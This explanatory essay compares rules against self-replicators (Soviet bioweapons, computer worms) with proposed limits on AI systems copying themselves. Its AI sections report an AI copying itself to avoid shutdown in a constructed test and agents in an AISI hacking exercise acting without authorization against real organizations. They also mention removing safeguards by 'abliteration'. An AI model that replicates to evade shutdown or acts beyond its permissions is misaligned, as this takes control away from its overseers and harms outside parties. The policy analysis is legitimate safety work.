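Jacobstein also wrote that nations were violating the Biological Weapons Convention "on a massive scale even before the ink was dry". He named no country, but the description fits the Soviet Union. Hughes recounts how it helped draft the convention, signed it in 1972 and then secretly expanded its weapons program. Within two years Soviet leaders had set up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories supposedly making civilian drugs and vaccines. The whole weapons program eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

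In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people downwind. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States raised suspicions in 1980, but some respected Western scientists found the meat story plausible. The Biological Weapons Convention gave nobody the right to inspect the site. A member could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

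The program became much harder to deny in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the work. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program and ordered an end to it. By then the breach had lasted nearly two decades, almost as long as the treaty had existed.

The lack of inspection concealed the breach and also allowed mistrust to persist. Ken Alibek, another senior official who defected, said that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too. In fact, the United States had given up its offensive program in 1969. A promise that nobody can check gives little reassurance to a suspicious rival, who may cheat to avoid falling behind.

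The Convention still had some value because it gave other governments a standard to accuse the Soviet Union of breaking, and Yeltsin could not defend the program as a sovereign right. Governments continue to rely heavily on such disapproval. The 2022 US strategies treated a commitment to norms as a primary control on biological weapons, according to War on the Rocks' *The Biological Weapons Taboo*.

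But the taboo is mainly against using such weapons, and the Soviet Union does not seem to have used the ones it made in this period. Building a dangerous self-replicator may be enough to cause a disaster, even if nobody intends to use it. The Sverdlovsk outbreak ended because anthrax rarely spreads from person to person. If the laboratory had leaked something that could multiply outdoors, it could have kept spreading long after the laboratory closed.

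Hughes, who wants international inspectors, concedes that inspection is getting harder as laboratories shrink. He puts some of his hope in open societies, where unions, journalists and citizens' groups can investigate and raise the alarm. That helps against a university or company in a democracy, but it would have done little about Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme.

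### Worms and the law

Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine without a user's help, are the self-replicators that people have released most often. On 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released one to demonstrate how weak security was. He intended it to spread widely without attracting attention.

Morris's worm checked whether a computer already had a copy. He expected administrators to protect their machines by making them falsely report one, so he programmed the worm to install itself one time in seven even when a computer reported a copy. He badly underestimated how often the worm would check the same machine. Copies piled up until computers slowed to a halt, about 6,000 of them by the usual estimate, or a tenth of the internet. Morris had a friend anonymously send out instructions for stopping the worm, but the network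 was so clogged that they arrived too late.

A reporter identified Morris within days. In 1990 a jury convicted him under a 1986 US law on computer fraud, and the judge sentenced him to probation, community service and a fine of about $10,000. On appeal, Morris argued that he had never meant to do damage. The court ruled that prosecutors had to prove only that he meant to enter the computers without permission. This precedent is useful for drafting laws on replicators, because a person who releases one may sincerely expect it to stay under control.

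Countries without such a law could do much less. In May 2000 the ILOVEYOU worm spread by email from the Philippines to millions of computers worldwide. Investigators soon found a suspect, but prosecutors dropped the case because Philippine law did not forbid writing or releasing a worm. The country passed a law the next month, too late to apply to the suspect.

Legislators also moved from punishing people for releasing malicious code towards punishing them for making it. In a 2001 Council of Europe treaty on cybercrime, members agreed to outlaw making or distributing programs designed mainly for breaking into or damaging computers, if the maker intends someone to use them for a crime. But makers can easily deny this intent. The Austrian programmer Freitas and Merkle describe, for example, put his virus-writing program online with a notice that it was only for education.

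Freitas and Merkle also report that the most skilled virus writers had something like a professional ethic against releasing viruses. One kept his main computer off the internet so that nothing could escape. Some sent each new virus to antivirus companies, which could then block it. The experts mostly didn't release viruses themselves, but many published their code, which greatly increased the number of people able to do so. Less skilled people, whom the experts despised as "script kiddies", downloaded the code and set it loose.

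Neither the law nor this code stopped governments from releasing worms. In June 2017 a worm called NotPetya spread from Ukraine and did billions of dollars in damage to companies around the world. American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over the attack in 2020, but Russia does not extradite its citizens.

### Cost, secrecy, motive and repair

The cases differ in several ways that affect whether a rule is likely to hold.

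| Case | Cost of entry | Visibility | Reason to break the rule | Can a breach be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu pause | A specialized high-containment laboratory | Fairly high, in a small field that publishes | Scientific priority; possible help against pandemics | Perhaps not, if a virus escaped |
| Self-spreading vaccines | Fairly low; existing methods are enough | High; public grants and papers | Disease control, with little obvious profit | No, if the virus keeps spreading |
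| Gene-edited babies | Low for a skilled fertility clinic | Low until the birth | Fame, and perhaps a later business | Not for the children, but it spreads only by inheritance |
| Soviet weapons | Very high | Low for nearly two decades | Military advantage | Mostly, by destroying stocks |
| Computer worms | One person and a computer | High once released, though the author may stay hidden | Curiosity, crime or war | Mostly, with patches and backups |

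Breaches are more frequent when a self-replicator is cheap to build. Computer worms have been common for decades because a teenager can write one. High cost keeps out hobbyists and most companies, but not a government that sees a military use. The most expensive of these projects was also the largest and longest breach.

A mirror bacterium would currently be expensive too, and it seems a poor weapon, since nobody could keep it out of their own country. The same risk did not stop the Soviet program from working on smallpox, which is also contagious and could have spread back, but Soviet planners could at least vaccinate their own people. Governments' reluctance may therefore depend partly on the lack of a reliable defense against mirror bacteria. If so, developing one would reduce the danger of an accident but slightly increase the temptation to build a weapon.

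The Soviet case also suggests that a breach rate of 0.0001, or 0.01 percent, is too low for governments. The Biological Weapons Convention has roughly 190 members. If only one had ever cheated, the breach rate would be about 0.5 percent, fifty times higher, and Hughes believes several other countries cheated as well. At 0.5 percent each, 20 capable groups would have nearly a 10 percent chance of at least one breach, compared with 0.2 percent at the lower rate. The comparison is crude because most members never wanted biological weapons, so the rate among those that were tempted must have been higher still.

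Secrecy matters most when someone has a strong motive to break a rule. Researchers who want credit for a discovery have to publish it, so anyone who broke the flu pause would have had to hide the result or admit the breach. He Jiankui also wanted recognition and planned to reveal what he had done. Soviet weapons scientists did not need public credit, and neither would a company that treated its methods as trade secrets.

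How many times a rule can be broken without lasting harm depends on whether people can repair the damage. Worm writers have broken the law thousands of times, yet people still use the internet because administrators can patch machines and restore files. A rule against building a replicator that nobody can recall would have to work every time.

### What the law added

Law added the most where a person had already rejected the norm. Disapproval did not stop He Jiankui, but a prison sentence took him out of the laboratory and gave potential imitators a reason to hesitate. Ordinary regulation was useful too. The European Medicines Agency could refuse the Spanish rabbit vaccine under the rules that apply to any animal medicine, so keeping it off the market did not require a special ban on self-spreading viruses.

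Law was less useful for starting restraint quickly. The flu researchers announced their pause about four months after Fouchier's talk in Malta, while the American funding rules took another year. During that year, the researchers' own promise was the main restraint on the work. Laws without inspection bound governments little more than promises alone did. The officers accused of releasing NotPetya have been indicted but not tried.

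Much of the law in these cases also came too late. China defined its new crime after He Jiankui's experiment, and the Philippines outlawed malicious code after ILOVEYOU. Both countries could learn from a first offense because it did limited harm. A legislature cannot count on the first dangerous self-replicator doing limited harm, so it has to outlaw building one before anyone does.

The police also have to hear about a project in time to stop it. Random audits like those in the US research policy may help, but in the cases here the most valuable information often came from people close to the work. Pasechnik worked for Biopreparat before he exposed it. In 2004, informants hoping for a $250,000 reward from Microsoft led the police to the German teenager who wrote the Sasser worm. The scientists who knew about He's plans had no comparable incentive to report them and no obvious authority to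 contact. A law on dangerous self-replicators could protect and reward people who report a project, and name an authority that must investigate it.

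## Do the same rules suit AI systems that copy themselves?

A law against copying AI models would stop the whole industry, whereas a law against making mirror bacteria would interrupt almost nobody's work today. A company with millions of users runs many copies of one model and starts more when demand rises. Engineers keep backups, and everyone who downloads a model with public weights makes another copy. This is harmless as long as a person or company controls where the copies run and can delete them. People who want a limit have therefore aimed it at copying without human approval.

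A developer can also unintentionally produce an AI model able to copy itself, whereas nobody would build gray goo or a mirror bacterium by accident. An AI agent is a model connected to tools that let it operate a computer. It needs much the same skills to install itself on a second machine as to install any other large program there, and developers have reason to build those skills because customers pay for them.

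### Three proposed limits

In March 2024, senior scientists from China and the West agreed on a list of red lines for AI at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) would rule out any AI system with the ability to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help. The rule covers exact copies and any new system of similar or greater ability that the AI creates. The scientists wanted governments to register the most advanced models, and developers to show convincingly that their models would not cross the red lines.

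In March 2025, the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* discussed limits on AI behavior. One was that "AI systems must not autonomously create copies of themselves", because copying weakens human control, particularly if the system can evade a shutdown. The contributors, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, stressed that listing a rule did not mean they wanted it in regulations.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asked governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including George Church, a geneticist who worries that people might make mirror life to cause mischief. The call's main text does not mention self-copying, and the campaign does not endorse any specific red line. Its organizers do give, as one example, a ban on "the development and deployment" of systems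 "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization".

IDAIS and the organizers of the Global Call would forbid AI systems from having the ability to copy themselves without approval, while the Forum's wording forbids the act. A model that had this ability but never used it would be illegal under a ban on the ability but legal under a ban on the act.

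The wordings that mention approval do not specify whose approval counts. A criminal who orders a model to spread across other people's computers has explicitly approved the copying, and one who also supplies the passwords has assisted it. IDAIS's rule, read literally, would allow the copying in the second case. A legislator could prevent this by requiring permission from the owner of each computer and from whoever is legally responsible for the model.

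### Is self-copying easy to define?

Self-copying is easier to define than most other behaviors on these lists. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, contrasts self-copying with "power-seeking". An AI that asks for more computing time to finish a customer's job is gaining resources, and it is hard to decide when that becomes power-seeking. Copying involves identifiable actions, and an investigator can check whether a second copy is running.

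Some agents routinely start helper agents that run on the same model, and programmers have long used evolutionary algorithms, in which candidate solutions to a problem copy themselves inside one program. Both are borderline cases that a ban on "self-replication" might cover. Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai used a narrower definition in their tests, counting only a separate, running copy that could do everything the original could and did not depend on the original to keep working. That definition would exclude a helper agent that stops when its parent stops, as well as a candidate solution inside a larger program.

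### What the tests have found

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues tested 32 AI systems, each built on a different model with public weights. The models came from companies such as Meta, Google, Microsoft, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The researchers told each system to copy itself to another device, gave it no instructions on how, and did not step in. Each system had ten attempts, and 11 of the 32 succeeded at least once.

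Larger models tended to do better. A model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers in its weight file) succeeded in one of ten attempts, while one with 123 billion succeeded in seven of ten. The smaller model can run on a personal computer. Ten attempts is a small sample, so some of the 21 systems that failed may have had the ability too. A system that succeeds one time in five would fail all ten attempts about 11 percent of the time (0.8^10).

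The main objection to the study is that its setup was unrealistic. The systems were following an order to copy themselves, they had access to the target device, and no administrator was trying to stop them. The researchers reported that in another scenario, a system copied itself without explicit instructions after learning that people intended to shut it down. But they had constructed that scenario too, so it does not show how often a model would do this in ordinary use.

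OpenAI and Google DeepMind had earlier tested their own models on separate skills needed for replication and concluded that the risk was low. Sid Black and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested separate skills in 2025 and found that models could do many of the tasks but did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating on their own.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review published in October 2026, compared the two 2025 studies. It rated the Fudan results as weak evidence that AI systems can replicate autonomously, and AISI's as weak evidence that they cannot. Neither team had shown a system that kept copying itself while finding its own computing power and avoiding detection. The results conflict less than the ratings suggest, because the Fudan team tested one complete but easy task while AISI tested many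 parts of a harder one.

Both studies used models that are now old. In October 2026 Zhou and Freeman reported that GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and stronger models could complete the whole process in simplified tests. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. At their past rate of improvement, these small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. Zhou and Freeman work for Anthropic, an AI developer, so their results are not independent, but the company has no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate this danger in cheap models that anyone can run.

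Some AI systems can therefore copy themselves, at least when nobody tries to stop them. It is unclear how long a population of copies would last on the internet, where administrators patch machines and owners unplug them.

### The cost of banning the ability

A ban on the ability to self-replicate would have come too late for the 11 models in the Fudan study, all of which were public by the end of January 2025. People around the world had downloaded them, and no government could have recalled every copy. IDAIS had wanted working tests for its red lines before there was a meaningful risk that anyone would cross them.

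The ban would also block much more useful work than a ban on gray goo or mirror bacteria would. Pan and colleagues found that models that copied themselves successfully tended to be better at reasoning, language and following instructions. They saw successful copying only in models that scored above 39 on LiveBench, a general test of ability. If that pattern holds, developers would have trouble removing the ability to self-copy without making a model worse at ordinary tasks. Z.ai signed the Global Call, yet the organizers' example would probably make its own GLM-5.2 illegal.

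A ban on the ability becomes more practical if it applies to the whole system, including the computers and permissions around the model. Pan and colleagues mostly left out models that companies run only on their own servers. An agent built on such a model can copy its software to another machine, but the copy must contact the company's servers for every decision. If the company switches the model off, both the original and the copy stop. This is close to the nanotechnologists' broadcast architecture, with the company's servers as the transmitter.

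A company could keep a very capable model from copying itself by guarding the weights and limiting what its agents may do. It loses this control if it publishes the weights, because anyone can then run the model and give it full access to its own files.

A ban on the act would spare useful models, but a court cannot fine or imprison an AI system, so the law has to hold its developer, operator or user responsible. Existing computer crime laws, such as the one used to convict Robert Morris for his worm, cover a person who deliberately sends a program into other people's machines. They fit poorly when a model spreads without being told to, because no person intended to enter those machines. A new law would need to require developers and operators to take reasonable steps to prevent this.

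The OECD post goes further and proposes that developers prove before deployment that their systems will not cross a red line. It concedes that for many current systems, "probably they cannot". To be 95 percent confident that a model copies itself without approval in fewer than one task in a million, a tester would have to run about three million tasks without seeing it happen once. That test would cover only ordinary use. People who want a model to misbehave search for unusual prompts that defeat its safeguards, so the average failure rate matters less than whether someone can find one prompt that works.

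The post compares this with nuclear power, where an operator must prove that a plant is safe even if nobody yet knows how to build one that safe. A regulator who applied this standard to AI today might have to refuse most agents. That would be a severe restriction just to prevent simple copying, but it might be reasonable for a model shown to be able to keep spreading against real defenses.

### Rules now in use

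AI developers were the first to write rules that cover self-copying. They did so in voluntary safety frameworks, where a company names dangerous abilities and describes what it will do if a model acquires them. According to Pan and colleagues, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all treated unaided self-replication as one of the gravest risks.

AI companies' safety frameworks mostly do not forbid models from being able to replicate themselves. A company tests for the ability and adds safeguards when a model crosses a threshold. Some thresholds are stricter, and the Global Call's organizers quote OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" of models with critical hacking ability until it has specified adequate safeguards. But companies can rewrite their own promises, and in April 2025 OpenAI moved autonomous replication from the risks it formally tracked to a list of subjects for further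 research.

Governments have passed laws that address self-copying by AI systems but do not ban it. The European Union's AI Act bans certain uses of AI, including social scoring, but not self-copying. Its preamble lists models "making copies of themselves" among the possible risks of the most powerful general-purpose models. Developers of those models have to assess and reduce such risks.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, mainly requires disclosure, although the OECD post lists it among state laws that prohibit high-risk uses and behaviors. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A company could follow these rules and still develop a model that can copy itself.

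Talks between governments have produced two recent texts. In September 2026 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published. They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, and UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and convene governments when models cross "capability thresholds". They did not say what the thresholds should be.

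On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration in Paris, which Government.nl published as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories included Britain, France, Japan, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to develop common methods for evaluating risks, including loss of control, and to share information about serious incidents. Developers also promised to have ways to shut down models, including during training and internal use.

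The promise covers only operations "within their control". It is useful while a model is still on the developer's servers, but it no longer applies once the model has copied itself to strangers' household devices, as Zhou and Freeman fear.

| Rule or proposal | Does it forbid the ability or the act? | Force |
|---|---|---|
| IDAIS statement | The ability, without human approval and assistance | None; a proposal by scientists |
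| World Economic Forum discussion | The act | None; an example |
| Global Call | Neither; its organizers' example forbids the ability | None; an appeal to governments |
| Developers' safety frameworks | Usually neither; the ability triggers safeguards | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act | Neither; developers must assess and reduce the risk | Law |
| New York's RAISE Act | Neither; developers must publish plans and report incidents | Law, from January 2027 |
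| September call by leaders | Neither | Political |
| Paris declaration | Neither; developers promise shutdown mechanisms | Political |

### The deadline at the end of 2026

No international agreement on AI red lines seems to exist in early December 2026, less than four weeks before the Global Call's deadline. The organizers had described a fairly modest year-end goal. Either someone would introduce a UN General Assembly resolution welcoming the red lines and inviting negotiations, or a group of willing governments would issue a joint statement to launch treaty talks. Neither seems to have happened.

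The organizers can point to some progress. They held six workshops in five countries, and participants at every one identified loss of control as an unacceptable risk. The two intergovernmental texts came out within a few weeks of each other, and the leaders' mention of thresholds leaves room for a red line later. But agreeing on when a company must stop is much harder than agreeing that a risk is unacceptable.

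The countries and companies that matter most have also stayed out. In *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), Stanciuc reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed the Paris text, which contained no shared limits on risk. CeSIA, the French AI safety group that helps run the Global Call, complained that the text was too weak. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in November. In *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke reported that Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

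The campaigners have also shifted their attention to recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems. On 24 September 2026 CeSIA and two other groups published AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). The groups recalled the deadline, urged all governments to open negotiations on thresholds, and asked for a limit on self-improvement. They did not mention self-copying, although IDAIS had put both in the same red line. A treaty on self-improvement alone could still permit a system that spread widely without getting smarter.

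### How evaluators could keep testing

The only way to learn whether a model can copy itself is to ask it to try. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) describes tests in which researchers told models to replicate and told them they were on an isolated network. A red line that outlawed such tests would leave regulators unable to tell which models were dangerous.

The three wordings differ in whether they allow these tests. The Global Call's example allows them, because a researcher who orders a copy has authorized it. IDAIS's rule requires human assistance as well as approval, but a tester has to withhold assistance to find out what the model can do alone. The Forum's wording forbids autonomous copying without mentioning approval, so a strict reading would rule out the tests. Neither group can have wanted to ban them, since IDAIS called for better testing and the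 Forum's contributors wanted rigorous evidence of safety. But a legislator who copied either wording would have to add an exemption for them.

An exemption would have to specify how isolated the test must be. In July 2026 AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models, giving them access to the open internet and disabling some safety filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took unauthorized action against real people and organizations. The institute noticed unusual data leaving its systems and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

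The agents were not being tested on self-copying, and AISI did not report that any of them had spread. But evaluators run such tests many times, which makes at least one failure more likely. If each run independently had a 10 in 122 chance of going wrong in this way, the chance of at least one failure in ten runs would be about 57 percent. The real rate would vary with the model and the task. A tester who wants a model to copy itself should therefore keep it off the internet entirely.

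Testing a model in isolation makes the results less realistic. The October review criticized existing studies for leaving out the obstacles a replicator would meet outside. Evaluators can include such obstacles without letting the model loose on the real internet, by building a closed network with its own defenses, imitation services and simulated administrators. The network will never match the internet exactly, but they can make it harder in stages and erase everything afterward. Researchers studying how a mirror bacterium would behave cannot do this, because they cannot build a copy of the biosphere or restore it from a backup.

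The exemption could require a tester to name a responsible person, keep a record of every copy, delete the copies at the end and report any escape. It should also protect developers who report that a model managed to copy itself during a test. If that result could get a company prosecuted for building the model, the company would have a good reason not to run the test.

### Building or releasing

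For mirror bacteria, a ban only on release would be too weak, because they could escape in a laboratory accident. But a developer could break a general ban on building AI models that can copy themselves without knowing it, because the developer cannot be sure whether a model has this ability until it has been trained and tested. A rule about what the developer must do after discovering the ability would be fairer and easier to follow.

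Publishing the weights is the next step that nobody can undo. The signatories in Paris acknowledged that people can remove a published model's safeguards, including by "abliteration", which alters the weights so that the model stops refusing requests. They also wanted to preserve the benefits of open models for research and safety. The Fudan study is one example, since outsiders could not have run it without public weights.

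A ban on publishing every model that can make a simple copy of itself would now achieve little, because such models are already public. A more useful rule would set a higher threshold. Governments could forbid developers to publish a model that had kept copying itself in a realistic closed network despite active defenses. This would leave most open models legal and stop developers from giving everyone a much more capable replicator.

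Restrictions on publishing would not prevent an escape during training, testing or internal use. AISI's agents acted against real targets while the institute was still testing them. Developers and evaluators should therefore have a duty to contain their models from the start, enforced by inspections and penalties for carelessness.

A narrow ban on building could still cover a finished replicator, meaning a model combined with the tools and instructions it needs to keep spreading to computers without their owners' permission. This is the AI counterpart of gray goo, and a company can build a capable model without making one. A law could punish anyone who knowingly assembled such a replicator, even before release, and exempt evaluators who built it inside an approved closed network. The law would not affect ordinary copying.
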